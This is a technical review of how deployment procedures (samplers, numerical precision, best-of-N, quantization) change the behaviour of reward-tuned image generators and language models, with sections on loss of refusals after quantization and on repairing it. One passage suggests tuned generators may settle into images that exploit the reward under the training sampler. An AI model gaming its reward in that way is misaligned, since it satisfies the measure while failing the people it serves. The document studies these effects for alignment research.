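For the original model, the two samplers agree closely at 100 steps or more, as the theory predicts. The tuned model has a gap of about 0.1 that doesn't shrink with more steps, so coarse sampling steps can't fully explain it. Each score has a standard error of around 0.05, and every row uses the same three training runs, so part of the gap could be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it is small compared with the gain of more than 1.6 that the tuned model kept under deterministic sampling at every step count in the table.

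Random sampling with 10 steps fails badly. Tuning improves the score by only 0.18, compared with 1.99 for deterministic sampling, also with 10 steps. The original model also does very poorly with random sampling here, which suggests that the steps are too coarse for so much noise. Testing the tuned model at 40 steps would not have revealed this failure.

Training at 40 steps may also have taught the model to correct errors specific to that step count. With random sampling, the original model scored 0.50 lower at 40 steps than at 100, while the tuned model scored almost the same at both. Some of the tuned model's large gain at 40 steps therefore probably came from correcting these errors, which is unnecessary at 100 steps.

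A comparison with constant noise supports the theorem's conclusion about the wrong schedule. The model tuned and sampled with σ = 1 scored only 0.01, against 0.88 for the model tuned and sampled with the memoryless schedule. The paper also lists 0.45 for the constant-noise model under deterministic sampling, but that row may contain a copying error, because its other four scores match those of a different tuned model to the last digit.

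### Training with noise and deploying without it

The experiments by Sheng and colleagues are closer to common practice. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used image generator, with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that treats each denoising step as a decision. They varied the amount of noise in training and compared random and deterministic sampling from the tuned models. The table shows the ImageReward scores of models trained for 200 steps to maximize ImageReward. Noise level 1 is the standard amount.

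| Training noise level | Deterministic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The model scored 0.32 before tuning in the main comparison. With deterministic sampling, the tuned model kept a large gain over that score at every noise level, though it always scored slightly lower than with random sampling. Noise level 1.2 gave the best result with both samplers, but the differences between levels are modest and may not hold for other models.

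The gap between the two samplers was larger before tuning than the 0.11 that remains at level 1.2. A separate comparison gives starting scores of 0.38 for deterministic sampling and 0.54 for random sampling, though the paper doesn't reconcile the 0.38 with the 0.32 above. On those figures, tuning added 0.54 to the deterministic score and 0.49 to the random one, so the gain carried over in full despite the remaining gap.

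The gap doesn't contradict the theorem either. Noise level 1 corresponds to the memoryless schedule in the limit of infinitely small steps, but 1.2 and 1.5 don't. Basic DDPO maximises the reward without the penalty that defines the theorem's target, and 200 training steps are unlikely to reach an exact optimum. The gap before tuning also shows that the original model and sampler were not ideal.

*ADT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes why even an untuned generator falls short of the ideal. In ordinary training, the network makes a single prediction from a real image with noise added. During generation, it works on its own earlier output, so errors can accumulate over a sparse sequence of steps, and guidance may alter its predictions further. Samplers can respond differently to these errors.

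Longer training gave less consistent results. When Sheng and colleagues trained on PickScore, another model of human preference, the ImageReward gap between random and deterministic sampling fell from 0.160 to 0.020 over 1,400 steps, while the PickScore gap fluctuated between 0.09 and 0.18. By step 1,476 the rewards had collapsed, and the gaps had jumped to 0.564 for ImageReward and 0.907 for PickScore. A developer who tracked only the random sampler's reward would have underestimated the damage to deterministic images.

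Random sampling doesn't always give better results. The researchers also tuned FLUX.1, a newer generator, with a method that mixes random and deterministic steps. After this tuning, deterministic sampling consistently scored higher on ImageReward than the mixed sampler.

### How much the reward-gap bounds explain

Sheng and colleagues also prove limits on how much the two samplers' average rewards can differ. They start with one-dimensional models whose original outputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and use the reward −(x − 1)² to move the outputs towards 1. For a noising process of length T, the gap is at most about 1/(2T) if the process only adds noise, and at most about e^(−T²)/2 if it also shrinks the original value.

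In the first case with T = 10, standard noise and a negligible penalty for moving away from the original model, tuning brings the average output to 1 with random sampling. The same tuned model averages 0.91 with deterministic sampling.

These examples are unusually favourable because tuning can only move the centre of the bell curve, so the network remains the exact score of some bell curve with noise added. The samplers disagree only because T is finite and the starting noise has a slightly wrong centre. Tuning could change a real network in many ways that leave it no longer the score of any distribution, and the result doesn't rule these out.

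Their more general bound, for a process of length 1, is

gap ≤ L C max(η, η²) √(1 + A).

Here η is the noise level, L limits how quickly the reward can change as the image changes, and A limits the average squared size of the network's output. C depends on the noise schedule and on how sharply the network's output varies between similar images. The bound correctly implies that the samplers agree as the noise disappears. But it applies to both tuned and untuned networks, so it stays above zero even for a perfect untuned model, whose true gap is zero. It therefore can't explain why a particular tuned model has a gap of 0.11.

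The paper also states that tuning can never reduce the reward under deterministic sampling below the original model's, because the tuned weights are optimal. This doesn't follow, since the weights are optimal for random sampling and not necessarily for deterministic sampling. The measured improvements are better evidence than this argument.

### Changing the solver or adding steps

A solver is the rule a deterministic sampler uses to approximate the ODE in a limited number of steps. Shen and colleagues write one step as a weighted sum of the current half-finished image and the network's prediction, with weights that depend on the solver. With small enough steps, any sound solver should reach nearly the same image from the same starting noise, so changing the solver matters most when the steps are large. The same reasoning suggests that extra steps should help, or at least not hurt.

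An ordinary generator predicts the direction of travel at a single moment, which is accurate only over a short distance. Some newer generators, called few-step generators, instead predict the average direction over a whole interval, so they can cross it in one jump. If their predictions were perfect, splitting a jump into smaller ones would not change the result.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FewStepRL*, tested this by preference-tuning a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with seven reinforcement learning methods. The model had already been trained by another method to generate images in four steps. The reward was the sum of PickScore, HPSv2 (another preference model) and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The researchers then sampled from the tuned models with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, using the same 256 prompts and random seed each time.

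Extra sampling steps improved the three rewards used in training little or not at all. From 4 to 32 steps, scores on HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, changed by between +1.0% and −6.8% for six of the seven methods. The four-step model from which all seven started lost 17% on HPSv3, and its ImageReward score fell from 1.11 to 1.02. By contrast, the original many-step generator improved from −4.49 to 9.96 on HPSv3, because four steps were far too few for it.

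Lin and colleagues infer that the tuned models inherited their decline from the four-step model. They also suggest that the tuned models' four-step images had settled into patterns that score well, possibly including some that exploit the reward under that sampler. The first explanation fits the starting model's larger decline. The second is plausible, but each training method ran only once and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

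The benefit of tuning can grow even when the tuned model's score falls, if the starting model's score falls further. The starting model scored 10.3 on HPSv3 at 4 steps, so a 17% loss brings it to about 8.5 at 32 steps. A tuned model that begins at 13, a typical score late in training, and loses 6.8% still scores 12.1. Its lead would grow from 2.7 to 3.6.

Some images changed greatly in ways the averages don't show. At 32 steps, two selected images were reduced to little more than text, and their HPSv3 scores fell from 12.18 and 11.36 to 0.32. Their CLIPScores rose, so a check based only on CLIPScore, a reward used in training, would have recorded an improvement. Other selected images became cleaner with 8 or 16 steps. For a picture of a panda making coffee, HPSv3 rose slightly at 8 steps and then fell at 32, when an extra cup appeared.

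One of the seven methods, FewStepGRPO, also switched from random sampling in training to deterministic sampling in evaluation. It raised the combined training reward only from 1.450 to 1.461, the smallest gain of the seven. When the researchers applied it to a video generator, the reward fell from 16.54 to 15.89. The change of sampler may have contributed, but the methods also differ in how they update the model, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

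### Tuning only the starting noise

In *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Miao, Poupart and colleagues (2025) left the image model unchanged and trained a second network to choose better starting noise for each prompt. They trained this network with a four-step generator, on a reward that combined preference and aesthetic scores. On a standard set of prompts, the average HPSv2 score rose from 27.61 to 27.84. The improvement shrank but persisted as the number of sampling steps increased.

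This approach depends on the sampler because the starting noise has to influence the finished image. An ideal memoryless sampler would remove that influence and the entire gain, although the same sampler is the safest choice for tuning the image model itself.

### Safety tuning and concept removal

The rewards in these experiments measure how attractive an image is and how well it fits the prompt. None of the experiments tests whether a generator tuned to avoid violent or sexual images still avoids them under another sampler. They also don't cover concept removal, which changes a model so that it can no longer draw a particular person, object or artistic style. Preference scores are a poor measure of either behaviour, because a forbidden image can be attractive and match its prompt.

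The memoryless theorem would apply to safety tuning if developers expressed the goal as a reward. Suppose the original model produces forbidden images 2% of the time, and tuning gives those images a reward of −4 and all others 0. Forbidden images then make up 0.04% of the intended distribution, and after ideal memoryless tuning every sampler would produce them at that rate.

The wrong noise schedule could leave a much larger risk for some starting noises. If a starting noise led to a forbidden image 99% of the time before tuning, it would still do so 64% of the time afterwards, according to the formula for the biased distribution. Such a starting noise might be rare enough to have little effect on the average.

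The general bound by Sheng and colleagues would not help with a yes-or-no safety label, because it requires the score to change gradually as the image changes, and a small change to an image can switch the label between allowed and forbidden. Concept removal methods that edit the weights without optimising a reward also fall outside the memoryless theorem, so their robustness to a new sampler has to be measured directly.

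## Does correcting numerical mismatch during reinforcement learning also fix deployment?

Correcting for numerical mismatch can stop a reinforcement learning run from collapsing, but the usual correction doesn't optimize the weights for the software that serves users. Making the training and sampling software agree numerically comes closer to doing that, as long as deployment uses the same software and number format as sampling did in training. The experiments below measured mathematics, logic, coding and general knowledge, but not refusals or honesty.

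### Two policies from one set of weights

Reinforcement learning for language models alternates between generating answers and updating the weights. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generation takes roughly 70% of the time. Developers therefore use fast inference software for it, such as vLLM, which is separate from the training software. The inference software generates one token at a time, while the training software processes a finished answer all at once. Their rounding errors therefore differ, so the same weights produce two slightly different policies, μ for sampling and π for training.

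Training tries to raise the average reward of π. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, is

E_π[R(y) ∇log π(y)],

where R(y) is the reward for answer y. But the answers come from μ, so without a correction the software computes

E_μ[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

This gradient is biased, because answers that μ writes more often than π count too much. Multiplying each answer's contribution by an importance weight, π(y)/μ(y), removes the bias:

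E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y)) R(y) ∇log π(y)].

If μ writes an answer 50% of the time and π would write it 40% of the time, the answer's weight is 0.8, and 0.5 × 0.8 gives the correct 0.4.

The weight for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences can compound. If π gives every token in an answer a probability 0.1% higher than μ does, the weight is about 7.4 after 2,000 tokens (1.001^2,000) and about 3,000 after 8,000. Differences in random directions partly cancel, but if they are independent and typically 1% per token, the weight after 10,000 tokens is still typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7.

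A few answers with very large weights can dominate an update. Truncated importance sampling caps the weights, for example at 2 or 3, and masked importance sampling discards answers or tokens whose weights are too large. Both methods make updates steadier but add some bias. Many systems also weight each token separately, which avoids multiplying the ratios for every token in an answer but ignores differences in how likely the two policies were to write the preceding text.

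### Why the deployment gap remains

Importance weights give the right gradient for π, the policy as the training software computes it. But users receive answers from inference software, so the deployed model is closer to μ, the policy as that software computes it. The weights therefore do not close the deployment gap that Qi and colleagues describe.

Suppose a model has one adjustable weight w. The average reward is 1 − (w − 1)² under π and 1 − (w − 1.1)² under μ. Training that perfectly maximizes reward under π ends at w = 1, where the reward under μ is 0.99, short of the 1 it would reach at w = 1.1. Importance weights can't close this gap because they only help training find the maximum under π.

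The loss in this example is the square of the distance between the two peaks, so a tenth of the distance gives a hundredth of the loss. A tiny, stable numerical difference should therefore matter little at the end of a successful run. It can matter more during training, when the difference may grow and the updates may start to exploit quirks of the training software.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, split the change in the sampling policy's average reward J from one update to the next into three parts:

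J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)] + [J(π_new) − J(π_old)] + [J(π_old) − J(μ_old)].

Ordinary training is designed to increase the middle part. If both policies start at 60% accuracy and an update raises π to 63% but lowers μ to 59%, the three parts are −4, +3 and 0 percentage points. The update improves the policy as computed by the training software but makes the sampled answers less accurate.

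Liang and colleagues use capped importance weights to propose an update, then copy the new model weights to the sampling software and generate answers to validation questions. They undo the update if π favours the good answers over the bad ones much more than μ does. In tests with 8-bit sampling, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 66.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.4% for capped importance weights alone and 64.4% for standard training. Undoing updates at random didn't prevent a collapse, even though it rejected 67.0% of them, compared with 53.5% for the validation check. The check is only an approximation, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees improvement.

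### The FP16 remedy

Qi and colleagues propose removing most of the mismatch at its source by using FP16 instead of BF16 for both sampling and training. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of possible sizes, and 7 for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits. FP16 uses 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa, and the three extra mantissa bits make its values eight times as closely spaced. As a result, when the sampling and training programs do the same calculation in a different order, their rounded results are much closer.

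The drawback of FP16 is its narrower range. It cannot represent numbers above about 66,000, and very small gradients can round to zero. Training software usually avoids this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. Qi and colleagues argue that range matters less in fine-tuning, because earlier training has already settled the typical sizes of a model's weights and activations.

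The researchers found that the mismatch for long answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16, measured by the logarithm of the whole-answer ratio. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy on them. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training framework.

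| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Yes |
| Capped weights per token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Yes |
| Masked weights per answer | BF16 | 95% | No |
| Uncapped weights per answer | FP16 | 99% | No |

FP16 also made training more stable or faster for a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model, a model related to Llama and a model trained with low-rank adapters. Under FP16, the choice of correction hardly mattered. BF16 training was also stable when the sampling software used FP32, but this made sampling nearly three times slower.

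Qi and colleagues say the deployment gap explains both the difference between the last two rows and a difference on the AIME 2024 competition (34% against 39%, or about one and a half problems out of 30). But the two runs also differed in gradient noise, and masked weights slow learning, as the paper notes. Scoring the same finished weights under both policies would measure the gap directly.

Another of their results suggests that number format alone has little effect on average accuracy. Before any further training, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. A mismatch can therefore ruin a training run, where errors feed into later updates, even if it barely changes the average score of a fixed set of weights.

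### Is low precision the root cause?

Later work supports the claim that numerical mismatch can cause a collapse, but not that BF16's low precision is the root cause. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, sampling software that reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly by using the same model code and always adding numbers in the same order. With ordinary sampling software, a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 29.3% during training and then fell to 6.7%. With VeXact, it reached 53.4%.

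Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, show more directly that BF16 can work if the training and sampling programs round in the same places. They ran both programs in BF16, each in either compiled or eager mode. Compiled mode merges several operations and keeps some intermediate values in FP32, while eager mode rounds those values to BF16 after each operation. Training was stable when both programs used the same mode, compiled or eager, and collapsed when the modes differed. With eager training, switching the sampler from compiled to eager mode restored stability even though it added rounding.

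Ke and colleagues also prevented training from collapsing in four Qwen models by changing only how the training software rounded the calculations that encode word order. They measured the mismatch before training in three of these models, where the change reduced the average by just 3.4% to 22.1%. Higher precision elsewhere sometimes increased the mismatch, because the training software then rounded less like the sampler. The average size of the mismatch therefore doesn't determine whether training is stable.

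*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the growing mismatch as a failure of optimization, tied to noisy gradients and the model's path through training. It proposes lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer. Rounding could still start the problem, and large updates could amplify it. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) points out that many systems also sample from older weights while training continues, and more precise arithmetic can't remove that difference.

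The evidence on the remaining deployment gap is mixed. In the VeXact experiments, capping the weights per token and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch gave almost the same training reward as having no mismatch. That reward was computed on answers generated by the sampling software, so it measures how well μ performs. A well-tuned correction apparently left little gap for this 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

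Another VeXact test suggests the opposite. In the first ten updates of a run with ordinary sampling software, 17.3% of token probabilities rose when the reward should have lowered them or fell when it should have raised them. None did with VeXact. The researchers take this as evidence that gains in the training software don't fully reach the sampler. But the percentage doesn't show how large the wrong changes were, and rounding can easily reverse a very small change.

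### When a rounding error selects another expert

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores many specialised subnetworks, or experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last slot, a difference in the fourth decimal of their scores can change which one processes the token. The two experts have different weights, so a tiny rounding error can cause a large difference in the output.

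Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a model with 24 layers. On average, the two programs chose different sets of experts in 3.69 layers per token, and they agreed in every layer for only 8.0% of tokens. Their log-probabilities for the leading candidates for the next token differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of cases, so one program's probability was at least 1.65 times the other's. In a comparable model without experts, the figure was 0.003%.

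Large differences between the two programs were more common when more layers chose different experts. They occurred in 4.5% of cases where no layers disagreed and 18.5% of cases where seven or more did. Different expert choices for earlier tokens may explain part of the 4.5%. Yu and colleagues didn't force the two programs to use the same experts, so they call routing a major amplifier of the differences but not the only cause.

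They also found almost no benefit from FP16. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three training runs. The last column shows results for their own method, which caps importance weights more tightly for tokens the model predicts with high confidence.

| Model | No correction | FP16 | Confidence-based cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 31.0% | 34.8% |
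| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 36.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 69.9% |

This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who found that FP16 helped a mixture-of-experts model. But all three of their comparisons on that model combined FP16 with importance weights, while Yu and colleagues treat FP16 as an alternative to those weights. The training problems also differed. Yu and colleagues used school-level questions, and the largest model could already answer 95% of them, so there was less to gain from a longer stable run.

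Another approach, routing replay, records the experts chosen during sampling and makes the training software use the same ones. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this biases the gradient, because experts that the training software would have chosen receive no direct update. Its method leaves the routing unchanged and discards the 8% of answers for which expert use differs most between the sampling and training software. Token probabilities can't always identify these answers, because two experts can give the same output while the updates go to different weights.

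When sampling and training ran in parallel, adding this filter to capped importance weights raised the best average AIME score by 5.5 points over the weights alone, and the combination beat routing replay by 4.5 points. These scores are the highest reached at any point in training, which can overstate how well a fluctuating run performs. The objection to replay also looks weaker for deployment, because Jin and colleagues define the bias relative to the training software's choice of experts, but users get the inference software's choice. Replay may bring training closer to what users receive, unless the recorded choices come from outdated weights.

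### Sampling at low precision on purpose

Some developers accept a larger mismatch in return for faster sampling. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sample in a version of FP8, an 8-bit format, that has only 3 mantissa bits. They train in BF16, with importance weights on tokens capped at 2. On an 8-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 accuracy closely followed that of an all-BF16 run, but it was noticeably lower without the importance weights. FP8 made sampling up to 44% faster when it was also used for the stored results from earlier tokens.

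On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the same recipe matched BF16 in one experiment. In another, the mismatch spiked at around step 700, and accuracy and answer length dropped. Using FP8 for training as well prevented this, and accuracy reached about 55% to 60%, similar to BF16. But when Qiu and colleagues used the 3-mantissa-bit version of FP8 for gradients too, training collapsed after about 500 steps because some gradients exceeded its range.

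*QaRL* goes further by sampling with 4-bit weights. The training software keeps the weights in BF16, but when it computes token probabilities, it rounds them to 4 bits and uses the same low-precision arithmetic as the sampler. It then applies the gradient to the BF16 weights as if they had not been rounded. The table compares average mathematics scores.

| Model | BF16 throughout | 4-bit sampling only | QaRL |
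|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 34.5% | 29.3% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8% | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.1% | 45.7% | 51.2% |

QaRL recovered most of the loss, and training the largest model was 1.3 times as fast as in BF16. However, the runs in the last column also used a new training objective, so matching the arithmetic may not explain the whole improvement. Gu and colleagues designed that objective because 4-bit sampling sometimes produced repetitive or garbled text in long answers, and one bad token could spoil the rest of the answer. The objective limits the influence of bad answers that have become much more likely, and excludes whole answers whose probability has changed too much.

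The two projects suggest that importance weights can correct a moderate mismatch but become unreliable as it grows. They were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model with FP8 sampling. They failed in one of the mixture-of-experts runs, and with 4-bit sampling Qwen3-8B still scored almost eight points below BF16. Matching the arithmetic helped in the last two cases. Gu and colleagues also tried storing the model's weights in FP16, but the gradients became invalid, so Qi and colleagues' remedy doesn't work in every system.

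### Is the training sampler the one that users get?

All of these methods compare the training software with the sampler used during training. If a company trains with BF16 sampling and then serves a 4-bit version, even perfect agreement during training would not remove the later rounding. A model trained with 4-bit sampling may also be tuned to that format's errors, so serving it in 16 bits would be a new change. The QaRL table gives only one score for each trained model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would change in another format.

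Sampling settings can differ as well. Qi and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without truncation when they compared the two policies, because other settings would themselves have changed μ. They used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 to compare accuracy across number formats. Neither FP16 nor BF16 makes the policies under these two sampling settings equal.

### Consequences for refusals and honesty

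The rewards in these experiments came mostly from checking whether a mathematical answer was correct. Some papers also tested the finished models on other subjects. Gu and colleagues included coding, science and general knowledge, where QaRL again scored higher than 4-bit sampling alone for all four models. Jin and colleagues included logic puzzles, and Yu and colleagues used three knowledge tests and two coding tests. These tests don't measure refusals or honesty, so any conclusion about those behaviours is an inference.

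A training collapse would probably damage refusals too, since it can leave a model unable to write coherent answers. If training stays stable, the deployment gap could be smaller for refusals than for mathematics, because numerical differences can accumulate over only the first few tokens of a refusal, compared with thousands in a long proof. This argument is weaker for reasoning models that write at length before deciding whether to refuse, and for mixture-of-experts models, where selecting a different expert can have a large effect on a single token.

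Honesty is harder to predict because honest answers have no fixed opening and a single late claim can make one dishonest. The reward would also be less exact, since a reward model might score an honest answer and a persuasive false one similarly. A small difference between μ and π could then change which of the two training favours. None of these studies tested this.

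## How can alignment be trained for a known deployment procedure?

Developers who know which inference procedure a model will use can train it to improve the final output of that procedure, not just a single ordinary answer. This has improved answers chosen from several samples, and related methods have restored much of the safety lost in some quantized models. However, training a model for one procedure can make it worse under another.

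### The best model depends on the procedure

Ordinary preference tuning raises the average reward of single answers drawn from the policy π. If a procedure T turns π into the deployed policy T(π), training should raise the average reward of answers from T(π) instead.

Best-of-N is a simple deployment procedure in which the system draws N answers and returns the one a scorer ranks highest. Its opposite, worst-of-N, represents an attacker who repeats a request N times and keeps the most harmful answer.

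Suppose model A's answers always score 6 out of 10. Model B's answers score 10 with 20% probability and 4 otherwise. The table shows how often each model has the better final answer.

| Procedure | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 80% | 20% |
| Best of four | 41% | 59% |
| Worst of four | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Ordinary tuning would favour A, which averages 6 points to B's 5.2. But B is better for best-of-four, because it has a 59% chance of giving at least one excellent answer in four draws. A is almost always better against an attacker who keeps the worst of four answers.

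### Tuning with a transformed reward

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, turn this idea into a training objective. They apply the same procedure to the tuned model and the reference model, then compare the two final outputs. The inference-time win rate W is the probability that the tuned model's output scores higher, with ties counting as half. Training maximizes

W(π) − β KL(π ‖ p_ref).

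They prove that ordinary preference tuning can solve this problem if the developer replaces the reward with a transformed one, R. The best policy, π\*, then has the same form as in ordinary preference tuning, with R in place of the original reward. R(y) is the derivative of W with respect to π(y), evaluated at π\*, which is the rate at which the win rate would rise if the model wrote answer y more often. But R and π\* depend on each other, and solving for both exactly in a real language model would mean considering every possible answer.

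Best-of-N is easier to handle because it depends only on how answers rank. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers to a prompt that a given answer beats. The reference model's own ranks are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let F(u) be the share of the tuned model's answers that rank below u. All N of its answers rank below u with probability F(u)^N, and the same is true of the reference model with probability u^N. The win rate is therefore

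W = 1 − N ∫₀¹ F(u)^N u^(N−1) du.

Differentiating this gives a transformed reward whose slope at rank u is N² F(u)^(N−1) u^(N−1). For worst-of-N, the slope is N² (1 − F(u))^(N−1) (1 − u)^(N−1). The slope measures how much a small improvement in an answer's rank is worth. At the start of training F(u) = u, which gives these values for N = 4:

| Rank of the answer | One draw | Best of four | Worst of four |
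|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Almost 0 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 8.5 | Almost 0 |

For best-of-four, improving an answer that already beats 90% of the reference answers is worth 34 times as much as improving a middling one. Poor answers hardly matter, because the scorer will probably discard them. For worst-of-four, nearly all the benefit comes from improving the worst answers.

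### What the transformed reward gained

In practice, Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 answers from the reference model for each training prompt and use them to estimate the rank of any new answer. They then transform the rank and run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. The transformations are simple approximations to the ideal ones, such as e^(10u) for best-of-four and −e^(−10u) for worst-of-four, where u is the estimated rank.

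They chose these functions by simulation, without training any language models. This works because, if no two answers tie, the win rate for a given transformation and β doesn't depend on the reference model or the reward model. The theory also assumes that the same scorer is used to train the model, pick answers in deployment and judge which model wins.

They tested the method on a version of Google's PaLM 2, with dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and with summaries of Reddit posts. At N = 4, its best-of-N win rate was up to 3% higher than the best alternative method's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries, and its worst-of-N win rate for harmlessness was up to 5% higher. These are the largest gains across a range of penalties for moving away from the reference model.

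Part of the improvement may come simply from using ranks. Reward models often score answers on different scales for different prompts, and ranks remove this inconsistency. Even with single draws and no further transformation, ranks gave better results than the other methods on both kinds of dialogue and similar results on summaries.

A larger reward model scored the final answers. Its scores matched human preferences about 77% of the time, roughly as often as people agree with each other on these tasks. A higher win rate for harmlessness means that the tuned model's worst answer was more often better than the reference model's, but it doesn't measure how many of those answers were still harmful.

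### Repeated attempts and majority votes

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) extends the approach to supervised fine-tuning and to other ways of combining answers. These include Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts is correct, and majority vote, which returns the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that one attempt is correct and P the probability that the whole procedure succeeds. For Pass@N,

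P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In reinforcement learning, the method multiplies the usual update for each problem by dP/dp, which here is N(1 − p)^(N−1). With N = 16, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 13.8, while one it solves half the time gets 0.0005. The second problem needs little further training because 16 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer. For supervised fine-tuning, the weight is (p/P)(dP/dp) because the training uses the logarithm of the probability.

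The weight is exact for Pass@N but approximate for majority vote, because the outcome of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers split the remaining votes. The majority-vote weight is largest for problems where the correct answer is close to winning. For best-of-N in reinforcement learning, the weight is N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of answers with a lower reward, so the highest-ranked answers get the most weight.

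The language experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a mathematics benchmark. After reinforcement learning for Pass@16, the model solved 40.0% of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 35.8% after standard training. After supervised fine-tuning for a vote among 16 answers, the model's accuracy with that vote was 25.9%, compared with 23.6% after standard training. The last two figures each have a standard error of about 2 points, so the benefit for voting is less certain.

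Ousherovitch and Tewari didn't test safety, but their formula implies a problem with using the reinforcement learning version to train refusals. If each answer to a harmful prompt is safe with probability s, all N answers are safe with probability s^N, and the prompt's weight is N s^(N−1). With N = 10, a prompt that gets a safe answer 99% of the time has a weight of 9.1, while one that gets a safe answer half the time has a weight of 0.02. Training would give little weight to the prompts on which the model is least safe. The supervised version avoids this because log(s^N) = N log s, which gives every prompt the same weight.

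### How much of a quantized model's safety loss comes from rounding?

The same principle applies to quantization, where T rounds the weights. The weights that work best before rounding may not work best afterwards, so a developer can optimize the rounded model's behaviour directly. Knowing what caused the loss of aligned behaviour first helps the developer choose a repair.

*Q-resafe* measures the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct fulfilled after several kinds of quantization. Before quantization, Llama fulfilled 0.3%. The next table gives results for three methods that include some fine-tuning on harmless data.

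| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% |

The paper attributes these losses to quantization, but going from 8 bits to 4 made almost no difference, so most of them probably came from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless.

AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it better measures the effect of rounding. In a harder test that varied the sampling settings, the 16-bit Llama model fulfilled 29.8% of requests at temperature 0.95, and the 4-bit AWQ version fulfilled 37.1%. With top-p at 0.7, the figures were 25.1% and 42.4%. The paper's text compares the 42.4% with results from easier conditions, which makes the effect of AWQ look larger than it was.

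### Repairing the weights after rounding

*Q-resafe* repairs a quantized model by using preference tuning to bring its answers closer to the original model's. Both models answer the same prompts, and the tuning treats the original model's answer as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected. Nobody needs to write or label answers by hand, but the developer needs the original model or another well-aligned one.

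The method then applies direct preference optimization, a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. It updates only the weights that seem most important, as measured by the size of each weight multiplied by its gradient, and stores the result in the same low-precision format.

On the 4-bit Llama model, updating the top 60% of weights lowered the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of processor time. Updating every weight lowered it to 1.6% but took 2.1 hours, while updating only the top 20% lowered it to 13.9%. For a model quantized with QLoRA, ordinary direct preference optimization reached the same 2.4% as the selective version but took three times as long. Selecting weights therefore seems to save time more than it improves safety.

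The repair raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 6.4 to 7.1, above the original model's 6.65. The repaired model probably learned something beyond its old behaviour, or the judge may have scored it higher for a change in style. The repair was less complete at lower precision, where the model still fulfilled 5.9% of harmful requests at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

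### Putting safety into the rounding step

Other methods change how the model is rounded, so they need no separate repair. Many quantization programs first multiply the weights by a matrix and the activations by its inverse. The matrix and its inverse cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same before rounding, but a well-chosen matrix lets the numbers be rounded with less error. The program usually picks the matrix that keeps the rounded model's outputs closest to the original's.

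Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second goal. They pull the rounded model towards the fine-tuned model and push it away from the pre-trained model, which is the version before fine-tuning. The loss is

KL(p_tuned ‖ p_rounded) − α KL(p_pre ‖ p_rounded).

They compute the first term over the fine-tuned model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second over the 500 tokens whose probabilities fine-tuning changed most. The calibration data consists of 128 samples of Wikipedia text and includes no harmful requests.

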